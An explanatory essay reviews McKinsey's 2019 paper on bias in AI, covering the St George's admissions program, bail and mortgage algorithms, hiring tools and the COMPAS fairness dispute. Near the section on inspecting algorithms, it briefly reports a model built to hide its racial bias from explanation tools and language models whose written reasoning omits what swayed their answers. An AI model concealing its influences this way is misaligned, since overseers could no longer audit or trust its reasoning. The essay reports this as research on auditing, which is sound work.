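# "Tackling bias in AI (and in humans)": the McKinsey Global Institute's 2019 paper

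## What is the paper, and what does it argue?

*Tackling bias in AI (and in humans)* is a seven-page survey of research on algorithmic fairness, the field that studies whether computer systems treat people justly when they help to decide who gets a job, a loan or bail. Jake Silberg and James Manyika published it in June 2019 in "Notes from the AI frontier", a series from the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company. Silberg was a fellow at the institute, and Manyika was its chairman. They argue that AI's decisions could be less biased than human ones or could make the problem worse, depending on how people build and use the systems.

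"The paper" below means this full text. A shorter web version, McKinsey Global Institute's *Tackling bias in artificial intelligence (and in humans)*, makes the same argument but leaves out the opening example and the boxed definition of bias. In October 2019, Manyika, Silberg and Brittany Presten adapted the material for executives in Harvard Business Review's *What do we do about the biases in AI?* (the HBR article).

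Silberg and Manyika give an overview and present no data of their own, so each claim is only as reliable as the study behind it. They are fairly open about how unfinished the field was. They write that statistical measures of fairness cannot capture a system's social setting. They doubt that anyone will ever produce a single definition of fairness, and they describe the work of setting standards for its use as "just beginning".

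The paper grew out of remarks for a symposium hosted by DeepMind Ethics and Society, a unit of Google's AI laboratory DeepMind. Legassick and Harding (2017), in *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society*, described the unit's purpose as helping technologists put ethics into practice and helping society direct the effects of AI. Manyika co-chaired the session on fairness and bias with Silvia Chiappa, a DeepMind researcher whose technique for making models fairer is among those the paper describes as promising.

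Silberg and Manyika's contribution to this survey is mostly what they select and emphasize, so their professional ties are relevant. McKinsey sells AI services, and the paper lists the firm's own AI unit, QuantumBlack, among the resources for readers. Silberg and Manyika thank staff of Google, DeepMind and Microsoft, among others, but do not mention that Manyika was an adviser to DeepMind's ethics unit. The New York Post's *Google creates ethics team to stop our future robot overlords* (2017) had reported that he was one of its six outside fellows, who were unpaid, according to the International Business Times. These ties don't make any particular claim false, but they are a reason to check whether the paper treats hopeful studies less critically than worrying ones.

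Manyika joined Google in early 2022 as a senior vice president, according to the biographical note in Manyika's *Getting AI Right* (2022). Nuwer (2026), in *James Manyika*, reports that Manyika was still a senior vice president, in a role that now also covered research. A Jake Silberg, probably the same person, later did doctoral research in biomedical data science at Stanford, though Silberg's page there does not mention McKinsey.

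### Learning from past decisions

The argument depends on how a machine learning model comes to make decisions. A developer starts with training data, which are records of past cases. Each record holds some facts about a person (grades, income, address) and an outcome. The model is a formula that turns the facts into a prediction. In the simplest kind every fact has a weight, and the prediction is a weighted sum:

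score = (weight 1 × grades) + (weight 2 × years of experience) + …

A training procedure starts with arbitrary weights, measures how far the predictions are from the recorded outcomes, and adjusts the weights to reduce the gap. It repeats this until the gap stops shrinking. The developer then applies the formula to new people.

That procedure does not separate good reasons from bad ones. The recorded outcome is sometimes an event, such as a borrower repaying a loan, but often it is a decision, such as a panel inviting an applicant to interview. In that second case, the model predicts what the panel would decide. If the panel used to mark down applicants with foreign surnames, the procedure will give foreign surnames a negative weight, because that brings the predictions closer to the record. Deleting the surname from the data may not help, because place of birth or a postcode can carry much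 the same information. Researchers call such a stand-in a proxy variable.

Silberg and Manyika use "bias" to mean systematic discrimination against people through the inappropriate use of certain traits, chiefly protected characteristics such as race, sex or disability. (Statisticians use the word more broadly, for any error that leans consistently one way.) Using a trait can be inappropriate even when the resulting prediction is accurate. In an example from the McKinsey Global Institute's web version, a mortgage model might correctly find that older borrowers default more often, but a lender who cut lending to them on that basis might still be breaking the law on age discrimination. Whether a use is inappropriate therefore depends on law and social judgment. That is probably as it should be, but it means that nobody can tell from the data alone whether a system is biased.

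Silberg and Manyika add that the absence of bias is not enough to make a system fair. For example, a program that rejected job applicants at random would not discriminate against anyone, but few of the people it rejected would consider it fair.

### The argument

Silberg and Manyika begin with bias in human decisions. Judges' personal characteristics can sway their rulings without their knowing it. Employers have granted interviews at different rates to candidates with identical CVs whose names suggested different racial groups. Some employers look at credit histories, which can hurt minority applicants, although nobody has established a definite link between credit history and conduct at work. Human decisions are also hard to inspect, since people may lie about their reasons or not know them.

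Silberg and Manyika argue that algorithms might do better than people for two reasons. A learning algorithm keeps only the variables that improve its predictions, whereas a person can be swayed by irrelevant details. Outsiders can also, in principle, examine how an algorithm reaches its decisions, which they can't do with a hiring manager. Silberg and Manyika repeat MIT researcher Andrew McAfee's slogan that the way to remove bias is to bring in algorithms, and they cite studies in which algorithms narrowed racial gaps.

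"Tackling bias in AI (and in humans)" also argues that AI systems can absorb human and social biases and apply them at scale, citing cases from criminal justice, hiring and face analysis. It attributes most of the problem to the underlying data, not the algorithm.

The paper draws two opportunities from this: using AI to find and reduce human bias, and improving AI itself, from the choice of data to the way organisations use the finished system. Most of the paper is about the second: how to define fairness, how to build it into a model, and where human judgment has to stay. It returns to the first near the end, with what may be its most interesting suggestion. An organisation that finds bias in a model trained on its own past decisions should not simply switch the model off, because the model's bias is evidence about those decisions. The paper ends with six proposals for practitioners and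 leaders.

The weak step in the paper's argument is the first of its two grounds for hope, that a model keeps only what improves its predictions. This is reassuring if the model predicts something worth predicting. But if it predicts what a prejudiced panel would have decided, prejudice improves its predictions, as the paper's opening example shows.

### The medical school

In 1988 the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that then investigated racial discrimination in Britain, found St George's Hospital Medical School in London guilty of discriminating in its choice of students. Lowry and Macpherson (1988) set out the facts soon afterwards in *A blot on the profession*, an editorial for the British Medical Journal.

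Geoffrey Franglen, the school's vice-dean and one of its admissions assessors, wrote the program at the centre of the case. According to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*, the school rejected three-quarters of its 2,500 yearly applicants on the written form alone. Franglen wanted to save the work of reading the forms and hoped to reduce inconsistencies between readers, so he studied how the assessors chose and designed the program to imitate them. Lowry and Macpherson report that by 1979, after he had modified it, its results had a 90 to 95 percent correlation with the selection panel's gradings. By 1982 it was doing all the initial selection. The application form did not ask about race, so the program inferred it from surname and place of birth.

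Franglen worked out the rules himself, which modern machine learning would not require, but he adjusted the formula until it reproduced past decisions, as a training procedure does. The result was predictably biased. IEEE Spectrum reports that a non-European name could lower an applicant's score by 15 points, and that women lost three points on average.

In November 1986, Joe Collier, a senior lecturer at the school, asked an administrator to enter the same applicant first as a white man and then as a non-white woman. In *a racist episode a necessary reminder*, Collier (2020) recalls the score rising from 19 to 37, on a scale where low scores led to interviews. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties. Lowry and Macpherson write that as many as 60 of 2,000 applicants a year may have missed an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin.

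So a non-European surname did improve the program's accuracy. The story gives more support to the other ground for hope, that outsiders can inspect an algorithm. Collier's test took a minute, and no one could have run it on the panel. IEEE Spectrum even claims that discrimination was rampant in British universities and that St George's got caught only because it had put its own discrimination into code. Still, the code remained in place for years. According to Collier, a senior committee reviewed the program before the school formally adopted it and saw nothing wrong, and when the administrator, William Evans, raised concerns in 1984, a manager told him to keep the matter confidential. Many of the staff did not know what the program contained.

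Lowry and Macpherson concluded that the program "was not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the ...". That is very likely mostly right, but the 90 to 95 percent figure does not prove it. The editorial calls the figure a correlation, IEEE Spectrum treats it as the share of cases in which the program and the panel agreed, and Silberg and Manyika call it accuracy, which are three different measures. If it was the share of agreement, the program and the panel disagreed on 5 to 10 percent of applicants, or 100 to 200 people a year out of 2,000. That is more than the 60 whom discrimination may have excluded, so the program could have been somewhat more or less prejudiced than the panel and still have matched it this well.

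### Was the program less biased than people elsewhere?

Silberg and Manyika note that St George's admitted a higher share of non-European students than most other London medical schools. They infer that the program, though biased, was less biased than the people choosing students at those other schools. That inference does not follow, although the premise is true. Lowry and Macpherson report that 12 percent of students at St George's had non-European names, compared with 5 percent at Westminster Medical School.

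The share of students who come from minorities reveals little without figures on who applied. Suppose two schools each have 1,000 applicants and 100 places. At the first, 300 applicants come from minorities and 12 get in, a success rate of 4 percent, against nearly 13 percent for everyone else. At the second, 50 applicants come from minorities and 5 get in, a rate of 10 percent, the same as for everyone else. The first school has the more diverse student body, but it is the one where minority applicants do worse than others. Lowry and Macpherson made this point in 1988 and noted that the figures for applicants could not be obtained because the form did not ask about race, a question the Commission recommended adding.

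The dates are a further problem, and perhaps a worse one. The 12 percent matches a survey that Collier and Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at St George's, published in 1986. According to Gulliver (2019), in *Psychiatrist who started a quiet revolution in medicine*, they went through the names of students sitting their final examinations at 11 London schools in June of 1982, 1983 and 1984. A British medical degree takes about five years, so those students had applied in the late 1970s, before the program took over from human selectors. Even if the selectors' record can stand in for the program's because the program copied them, the comparison is then between selectors at St George's and selectors at other schools, and doesn't show how algorithms compare with humans.

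A proper test needs the qualifications of both successful and unsuccessful applicants. McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995), in *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, made the same objection to the 1986 figures and then ran such a test, following 6,901 people who applied in 1990. Among British applicants with comparable qualifications and backgrounds, the odds of acceptance were 1.46 times as high for white applicants as for the rest. The same researchers had found a ratio of 2.7 among 1986 applicants. A non-European surname predicted rejection better than ethnic origin did, which suggests that selectors were reacting to names on forms. The disadvantage was statistically significant at 12 of the 28 British medical schools.

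The example still supports part of what Silberg and Manyika wanted it to show. Selectors at other schools probably were biased, with or without a computer, but nobody can now tell from the shares of students whether they were more biased than Franglen's program. The Harvard Business Review article, published four months later, keeps the case and still mentions the higher share admitted, but it drops the inference. It makes a more modest claim instead, that "simply returning to human decision-makers would not solve the problem either". The facts support this claim, since the program had got its rules from the human decision-makers.

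## Are algorithms less biased than people, and where does their bias come from?

To compare an algorithm fairly with a person, a researcher needs cases that both have judged and a record of how those cases turned out. The medical school example has neither. Silberg and Manyika's main evidence for optimism, a study of bail in New York and another of mortgage lending in the United States, comes closer.

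### Bail in New York

After an arrest, a judge decides whether the defendant awaits trial at home or in jail. New York law required judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would fail to return to court, so a good decision depended on predicting that risk accurately. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained a model on several hundred thousand New York City cases from 2008 to 2013 and estimated what would have happened if judges had followed it.

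It is hard to compare the model's decisions with judges' because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have returned to court. Kleinberg and colleagues got around this partly by relying on the way cases are assigned to judges more or less at random, so that lenient and strict judges see similar defendants. They took the defendants whom lenient judges had released and had the model jail the riskiest of them until its release rate matched a stricter judge's. Since all these defendants had been released, the outcomes were on record. The model's choices led to fewer missed court dates than the stricter judges' did.

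Across all cases, they estimated that the model could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7 percent while jailing as many people as the judges did, or jail up to 41.9 percent fewer people with no increase in missed dates. These figures are less certain because they assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with similar records.

According to the McKinsey Global Institute's web version, this work shows that algorithms "could help reduce racial disparities". "Could" is the right word, because better prediction did not reduce the disparity by itself, and someone would still have had to choose to reduce it. If defendants had simply been ranked by predicted risk, about 90 percent of those jailed would have been Black or Hispanic, compared with 89 percent under the judges. Kleinberg and colleagues reduced the share to about 80 percent with little sacrifice by limiting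 how many people could be jailed from each group. Missed court dates still fell by 22.7 percent.

All of this is a simulation on old cases, in which no judge saw a score. New York later got a real tool, and Ludwig and Mullainathan (2021) acknowledge funding from the nonprofit Criminal Justice Agency for building it.

### Mortgages

*Automated Underwriting in Mortgage Lending* (Gates, Perry and Zorn, 2002) compared human underwriters, who judge whether a loan is safe enough to make, with software called Loan Prospector. The software belonged to Freddie Mac, which buys mortgages from lenders and packages them into securities for investors.

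The three researchers were hardly neutral. Gates joined Freddie Mac in 1990, as she recalled in Duke University's *Interview with Susan Wharton Gates* (2021). Zorn worked there too, and Perry was a senior economist there for several years, according to the Urban Institute. The trade publication Inside Mortgage Finance suggested that the study might affect new class-action lawsuits against Freddie Mac and its rival Fannie Mae. The McKinsey web version cites the study only as "another study".

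The sample was nearly 1,000 loans that Freddie Mac had bought in 1995 as part of an affordable housing initiative. Human underwriters had rated each loan as acceptable or doubtful. The researchers ran the same loans through the 1995 and 2000 versions of the software and then checked which borrowers had fallen 90 days behind. Gates, Waldron and Zorn (2003), in *Automated Underwriting*, a follow-up from Freddie Mac, give the results for each combination of human and software ratings. Adding these up gives the following picture:

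| Who judged | Loans accepted | Late payment among accepted loans (average for the whole sample = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human underwriters | 51.5% | 1.03 |
| 1995 software | 44.8% | 0.21 |
| 2000 software | 87.4% | 0.70 |

The human ratings didn't help predict which borrowers would fall behind. Borrowers whose loans the underwriters accepted fell behind slightly more often than those whose loans they doubted. But the sample put the underwriters at a disadvantage. A lender had already approved every loan, so the test left out any bad risks its staff had turned away.

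The software was clearly better than people at telling good loans from bad, but the 1995 version accepted fewer loans than they did. The 2000 version accepted far more, partly because Freddie Mac had become willing to take on more risk, as the higher rate of late payment suggests. The researchers report that approvals rose with each version, particularly for minority families. But how many people get a loan depends on how much risk the company will accept as well as on how well the software predicts.

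A later study from outside Freddie Mac, Johnson and Tzur-Ilan's *Automated Underwriting and Housing Market Dynamics* (2025), compared lenders that adopted Loan Prospector early with lenders that adopted Fannie Mae's system, which at first only automated the old manual rules. Loan Prospector raised lending at high multiples of income by 17 percent. The increase was spread across the range of incomes, but it also pushed up house prices, which offset some of the gains to borrowers.

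*How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?* (Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo, 2024) uses confidential data on recent applications. Lenders turned down about 18 percent of Black applicants in 2018 and 2019, more than twice the rate for white applicants. Among applicants with similar credit scores, debts and other risk factors, the gap was 2 percentage points, and some of that probably reflects risks missing from the data. A well-known study of the early 1990s had found a gap of about 8 points. Bhutta and colleagues attribute the smaller gap to better compliance with the law, and automation may also have helped.

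Lenders now seem to treat similar applicants much more alike. However, although the software isn't allowed to use race or neighborhood, it still recommends Black and Hispanic applicants for approval less often, largely because their credit scores are lower on average. In the Duke interview, Gates gave credit scores as an example of "implicit biases in the basic data". Fortune (2019) also reported on a study in which minority borrowers paid higher interest rates even when an algorithm handled the loan, though the gap was smaller than with in-person lending.

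### Faces and résumés

The two best-known cases on the other side do not compare algorithms with people. Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial programs that guess a person's sex from a photograph, using 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but the worst misclassified 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. This is very strong evidence that a program can work well on average but badly for one group. It is weak evidence about whether a person would do better at decisions that matter, such as hiring or jailing someone, because those decisions don't involve guessing a person's sex.

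A team at Amazon began building the abandoned hiring tool in 2014 to score job applicants from one to five stars, according to Dastin (2018) in the Reuters report *Amazon Scraps Secret AI Recruiting Tool*. The team trained the model on ten years of résumés, mostly from men. It learned to mark down résumés containing the word "women's", as in a women's chess club, and graduates of two women's colleges. According to Harvard Business Review, it also favored words such as "executed" and "captured", which are more common on men's résumés. Engineers removed the terms they had found but could not rule out that the model would pick up others, and Amazon disbanded the team by early 2017.

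Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, so nobody knows whether it would have treated women worse than the recruiters did. Amazon tested its own model, found the bias and dropped the project, which is roughly what Silberg and Manyika hope companies will do.

### When a person can overrule the algorithm

Most algorithms in courts and hiring make recommendations, and a person makes the final decision. This arrangement, called human-in-the-loop, can lead to unfair outcomes even when the algorithm's predictions are fair. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white defendants get the same risk score and are all recommended for release. A judge overrules the recommendation for 20 of the Black defendants and 10 of the white ones. Twice as many Black defendants as white ones go to jail, and improving the score would not change that.

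A 2011 Kentucky law required judges to consider a risk score and made release without cash bail the default for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, found that racial disparities in bail then grew. Judges in whiter counties followed the new default more than judges elsewhere. Individual judges were also more likely to overrule the default for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white defendants.

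Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, studied Virginia, where judges received risk scores when sentencing people for felonies. The scores changed sentences, but there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell. One reason was that judges remained lenient with young defendants, whom the algorithm rated as high risk because young people do reoffend more. This leniency may not have been a mistake, since courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy, and a score that predicts reoffending doesn't account for that. The New York simulation has the same problem, because judges who seem to predict badly may sometimes be pursuing a different aim.

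In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied what happens when bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city overrule an algorithm. They compared each judge's results with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, which separates skill from leniency. Overruling the algorithm raised pretrial misconduct (missed court dates and new arrests) by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and nearly 70 percent did worse than if they had overruled it at random.

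The other 10 percent of judges beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They were similar to their colleagues in demographics, politics and experience, but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, which the algorithm had no data on, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also became harsher on low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

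This undermines the idea that human review is a safeguard in itself. It doesn't quite justify removing the judges, because the best of them knew something useful that was missing from the data, but a court would have to measure its judges' performance to identify them.

### Advice in hiring

Hiring experiments suggest the opposite danger, that people follow a biased adviser too readily. In *Investigations of Performance and Bias in Human-AI Teamwork in Hiring*, Peng, Nushi and colleagues (2022) showed people eight short biographies and asked them to pick the four that belonged to, say, surgeons. Alone, people got 52 to 61 percent right, little better than chance, while two models got 78 to 89 percent. In this experiment, though, people often ignored a model's advice, so those who had it improved only to between 61 and 75 percent.

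Advice from some models made people's choices less gender-biased, while advice from others made them more so. People also made more correct choices with a simple word-counting model than with a neural network of similar accuracy, because they followed its advice more often. An organization therefore can't tell how biased its decisions will be by testing the model alone.

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, had 528 people screen résumés for 16 occupations with recommendations from a simulated AI system. Participants chose candidates of different races at equal rates when they had no advice or unbiased advice. When the recommendations favored one race, participants favored it too, up to 90 percent of the time. Participants in an experiment may be more careful about race than a tired recruiter with 200 applications to read.

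Advice can also make people more biased. In *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction*, Allan, Azcona and colleagues (2025) asked 782 people to choose character traits for strangers from photographs of their faces. Advice that matched gender stereotypes made people's choices more stereotyped, whether it was a list of traits or a description written by the language model GPT-3.5. Advice that went against the stereotypes reversed the bias, though it spread less readily. Judging strangers' faces is very different from making a hiring decision, but the result fits Peng and colleagues' finding that advice can push people in either direction.

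Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, gave several leading language models résumés that differed only in signs of race and sex. In simple tests, telling the models not to discriminate removed the bias. When the researchers added realistic details, such as a company's description of its culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10 percent, interview rates differed by up to 12 percent between groups. The models favored Black candidates over white ones and women over men, the reverse of what the older cases would suggest. A company that tested only for bias against Black candidates and women would probably have missed it.

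### Is the data to blame?

Silberg and Manyika write that the main source of bias is more often the underlying data than the algorithm, and they describe several ways this happens.

The simplest source of bias is data that record biased human decisions, as at the medical school. Models that learn language from news articles pick up gender stereotypes in much the same way.

Bias can also come from skewed sampling. If a training set includes few dark-skinned women, mistakes on them add little to the total error, so training does little to correct them. Buolamwini and Gebru found that lighter-skinned people made up about 80 percent of one standard collection of face images and 86 percent of another. They could not see the companies' training data, so the link between skewed data and the errors they measured is an inference. Harvard Business Review says only that the errors were "potentially"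 due to unrepresentative data.

A model's predictions can also distort the data it learns from later. For example, two districts may have equal crime, but if police have patrolled district A more heavily, they may have recorded 60 crimes there and 40 in district B. A model trained on these records sends the next patrols to A, where officers record still more crime, and the gap in recorded crime grows even though actual crime is still equal. Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, ran a commercial policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although surveys suggested that the two groups used drugs at similar rates.

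Silberg and Manyika's other example of feedback is weaker because it rests on a hypothesis. Latanya Sweeney found that searches for names common among Black Americans tended to bring up more advertisements containing the word "arrest", and she hypothesized that users' clicks may have trained the system to do this.

The claim about data is hardest to defend when developers choose a bad target, the thing they ask the model to predict. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019) examined such a case in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, published in Science four months after Silberg and Manyika's paper. American hospitals used the algorithm to choose patients for a program of extra care. They wanted to find the sickest people, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost, on the reasonable-sounding assumption that sicker people cost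 more.

The assumption failed because Black patients got less care for the same illnesses. At the same level of health, their care cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients' care. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted costs about equally well for both groups. But among patients with scores high enough for automatic referral to the program, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. If equally sick patients had been equally likely to get a place, the Black share of those getting extra help would have risen from 17.7 to 46.5 percent.

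The bias came from the developers' choice of what to predict. The cost records were accurate, so it is hard to call this a fault in the data. Obermeyer and colleagues trained new models on the same patients, using the same records and training procedure but different targets. The Black share of the highest-risk group rose from 14 percent when the target was cost to 27 percent when it was the number of chronic conditions. When the researchers worked with the manufacturer on a target that combined cost with health, the disparity fell by 84 percent.

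Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, made a different objection in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias Is a Data Problem"* (2021), arguing that choices in designing a model also create or amplify bias. For example, developers often compress a model by deleting most of its internal connections so that it will run on a phone. Average accuracy hardly changes, but the new errors fall mostly on unusual cases, because the model has lost the capacity it used to encode them. Members of groups that are rare in the data are therefore affected most. Adding noise to protect people's privacy can have a similar effect. Peng and colleagues' experiment offers some independent support. They trained both of their models on the same biographies, and the word-counting model had the more extreme gender gaps.

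Hooker's examples mostly start from uneven data, and compression would do little harm to a group that was well represented. Silberg and Manyika could point this out in reply, but it doesn't show that data are the *main* source of bias. When harm requires both an uneven sample and compression, there is no sensible way to divide the blame between them. Silberg and Manyika also give no count of cases to support the words "most often".

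The claim does most harm through the practical advice people draw from it. A team that believes bias comes from the data will collect more data. At the hospitals, more cost records would have made the estimates of cost more precise, but cost was the wrong thing to estimate.

### Are algorithms easier to inspect?

Harvard Business Review calls the human brain "the ultimate 'black box'". Algorithms are easier to test than people, as Collier's check at the medical school showed. Testing employers the same way takes months of sending out fictitious applications and reveals little about any one manager.

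Testing requires access, though. Buolamwini and Gebru could test the face programs because the companies sold them to the public, and Obermeyer and colleagues had a hospital's records. Freddie Mac kept the exact details of Loan Prospector secret, but Gates and colleagues point out that lenders' precise rules for manual underwriting were not public either.

The case is much weaker for explanation methods, which are meant to show why a model reached a decision. Two popular ones, LIME and SHAP, make small changes to an input and measure how the model's answer changes. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, noticed that the altered inputs look different from real ones, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them and hides its bias when it does. They built one that judged real defendants by race alone, and the tools attributed many of its decisions to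 an irrelevant feature.

Language models can write out their reasoning in plain English, but that reasoning doesn't always include what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) put hints in questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's answer. In those cases, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek's R1 39 percent. Both models are now old. Karvonen and Marks found the same problem in hiring, where models' written reasoning gave no sign of the racial and gender preferences in their decisions.

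Karvonen and Marks did find a better method. In the models whose internals they could access, they located the patterns of activity that represented race and sex, and neutralized those patterns while the model read a résumé. The gap in interview rates fell below 2.5 percent in every test. Researchers can't do this with a human hiring manager, but it works only for traits they have thought to look for, and only if the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

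## Can fairness be defined, measured and built into a model?

Karvonen and Marks tried to close the gap in interview rates between groups, which was clearly the right aim because the résumés were otherwise identical. Real groups usually differ in other ways too, so the right figure is less obvious. Silberg and Manyika give the example of an image search. In July 2013, women made up only 11 percent of the people in Google's top 100 images for "CEO" but 27 percent of American chief executives, according to research that the University of Washington (2015) described. Silberg and Manyika repeat a question from Kate Crawford, a co-founder of the AI Now Institute, who asked what share would have been fair. It could be the real share of women among chief executives, or it could be half, if the images should show how things ought to be.

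The same research gives some support for aiming above the real share. Volunteers who looked at altered search results slightly changed their estimates of how many women worked in an occupation. But a page showing equal numbers of men and women would mislead anyone who wanted to know how many women run companies. Eleven percent was too low on either view, so people could agree there was a problem without agreeing on the solution.

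The University of Washington reported that Google's results for "CEO" later came to match the statistics, but that adding "United States" brought up fewer women again. In *Has CEO Gender Bias Really Been Fixed?*, Feng and Shah (2022) could still trigger heavily skewed results on Google and three other search engines.

### Individuals and groups

Individual fairness means treating similar people similarly. De Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, a set of Harvard lecture notes, gives the usual formal version:

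D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) measures how different they are in the respects that matter. M(x) is the model's treatment of x, given as a probability for each outcome, and D measures how different the two treatments are. The treatments may differ no more than the people do. If two loan applicants are 0.05 apart on the agreed scale, a lender may give them approval chances of 70 and 74 percent, but not 70 and 90.

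Choosing d is difficult because someone has to decide, for example, whether an applicant who took three years off to raise children is similar to one who did not, and most of the disagreement about fairness is over such judgments. De Raaij mentions the idea of asking randomly chosen people how similar various pairs seem and having a computer learn d from their answers, though it would presumably learn their prejudices too.

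Group fairness avoids this by comparing rates. The simplest version, demographic parity, requires the model to select the same share of each group. De Raaij shows that a model can satisfy demographic parity and still be wrong about everyone in one group. In the example, two groups of four people each include two who are qualified, and the model selects the two qualified people from one group and the two unqualified people from the other. Researchers therefore often compare error rates, and the best-known dispute in the field began with such a comparison.

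### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS is a commercial tool, made by the company Northpointe, that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. In 2016 the investigative news organization ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and matched them with later criminal records. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* sets out the method. The reporters treated any score of 5 or more as a flag for higher risk and a new arrest within two years as reoffending. Their counts were as follows:

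| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Did not reoffend, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| Did not reoffend, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| Reoffended, low score | 532 | 461 |
| Reoffended, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |

Among people who did not reoffend, COMPAS had flagged 45 percent of the Black defendants and 23 percent of the white ones. Among those who did reoffend, it had given low scores to 28 percent of the Black defendants and 48 percent of the white ones. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people.

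According to Chouldechova's *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), Northpointe replied that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, meaning that similar shares of the people it flagged in each group went on to reoffend. ProPublica's own figures were 63 percent for Black defendants and 59 percent for white defendants.

ProPublica and Northpointe were describing the same table of COMPAS scores and outcomes. ProPublica grouped people by whether they reoffended and looked at their scores, while Northpointe grouped them by score and looked at how many reoffended.

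*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in the cutoff date had left too many reoffenders in ProPublica's sample. Correcting it lowers the overall rate of reoffending from 45.1 to 36.2 percent but has little effect on the error rates that ProPublica emphasized. It is harder to correct for the difference between arrests and crimes. If police are quicker to arrest Black people for the same conduct, some of the racial difference in recorded reoffending comes from policing, and this affects both sides' figures.

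### Why both sides could be right

Chouldechova showed that the two findings are connected by a formula:

FPR = [p/(1−p)] × [(1−PPV)/PPV] × (1−FNR)

FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool flags. The base rate, p, is the share of the group who reoffend. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of flagged people who reoffend. FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, so 1−FNR is the share it flags.

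The formula comes from simple counting. Take a group of 1,000 people with a base rate of 50 percent, which means 500 reoffenders. If the tool catches 60 percent of them, it makes 300 correct flags. If 60 percent of all its flags are correct, it must have flagged 500 people, 200 of them wrongly. The group contains 500 people who did not reoffend, so the false positive rate is 200 out of 500, or 40 percent. Now take a second group with a base rate of 30 percent and a tool that performs equally well on both measures:

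| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders | 500 | 300 |
| Correct flags (60% of reoffenders) | 300 | 180 |
| All flags (60% correct) | 500 | 300 |
| Wrong flags | 200 | 120 |
| Non-reoffenders | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

Someone in group A who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged as someone in group B who will not reoffend. Group A has more reoffenders, so it gets more correct flags. It also gets more wrong flags, because these come in a fixed proportion to correct ones, and they fall on a smaller number of non-reoffenders. A designer could reduce the share of group A's non-reoffenders who are flagged to 17 percent and still have 60 percent of flags correct, but the tool would then catch only 26 percent of the group's reoffenders.

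In ProPublica's data, the base rates were 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white ones. A tool that satisfied predictive parity therefore had to have unequal error rates of some kind, though not necessarily the ones COMPAS had. COMPAS flagged 72 percent of Black reoffenders and 52 percent of white ones. By the formula, if it had flagged 52 percent in both groups and its flags had stayed as reliable, the false positive rate for Black defendants would have been 33 percent instead of 45.

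Two exceptions follow from the formula. If the groups have equal base rates, every term on the right can be the same for both, so their false positive rates can be too. If the tool predicts perfectly, PPV is 1, so the false positive rate is zero for everyone.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a cutoff. They considered three conditions. The first is calibration, which means that a score of 30 percent corresponds to a 30 percent chance of reoffending in each group. The second is that non-reoffenders have the same average score in both groups, and the third is that reoffenders do too. All three can hold only under the same two exceptions, and getting close to all three requires being close to one of those exceptions. The proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced,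 so it applies equally to judges estimating risk by instinct, although the conflict is harder to see in their decisions because they rarely write down a probability. Silberg and Manyika could have made more of this, given that their title includes humans.

The theorems don't settle who was right about COMPAS. Some writers hold that calibration is all that fairness requires of a score. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, disagrees, arguing that people don't ordinarily think a lack of calibration makes hiring unfair and that it is hard to see why algorithms should be different. Chouldechova considers what a high score leads to. If it leads to harsher treatment, a higher false positive rate for one group means that more of its members suffer that treatment without going on to reoffend. If it leads to extra support, a high score may be a benefit. I find this approach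 more useful because it ties the choice of measure to how the score affects people.

### One threshold or several?

A court or lender could even out the error rates by using a different cutoff for each group. Silberg and Manyika report that some experts think separate cutoffs may strike the best balance, particularly if the data behind the scores are biased, while others think a single cutoff is fairer to everyone.

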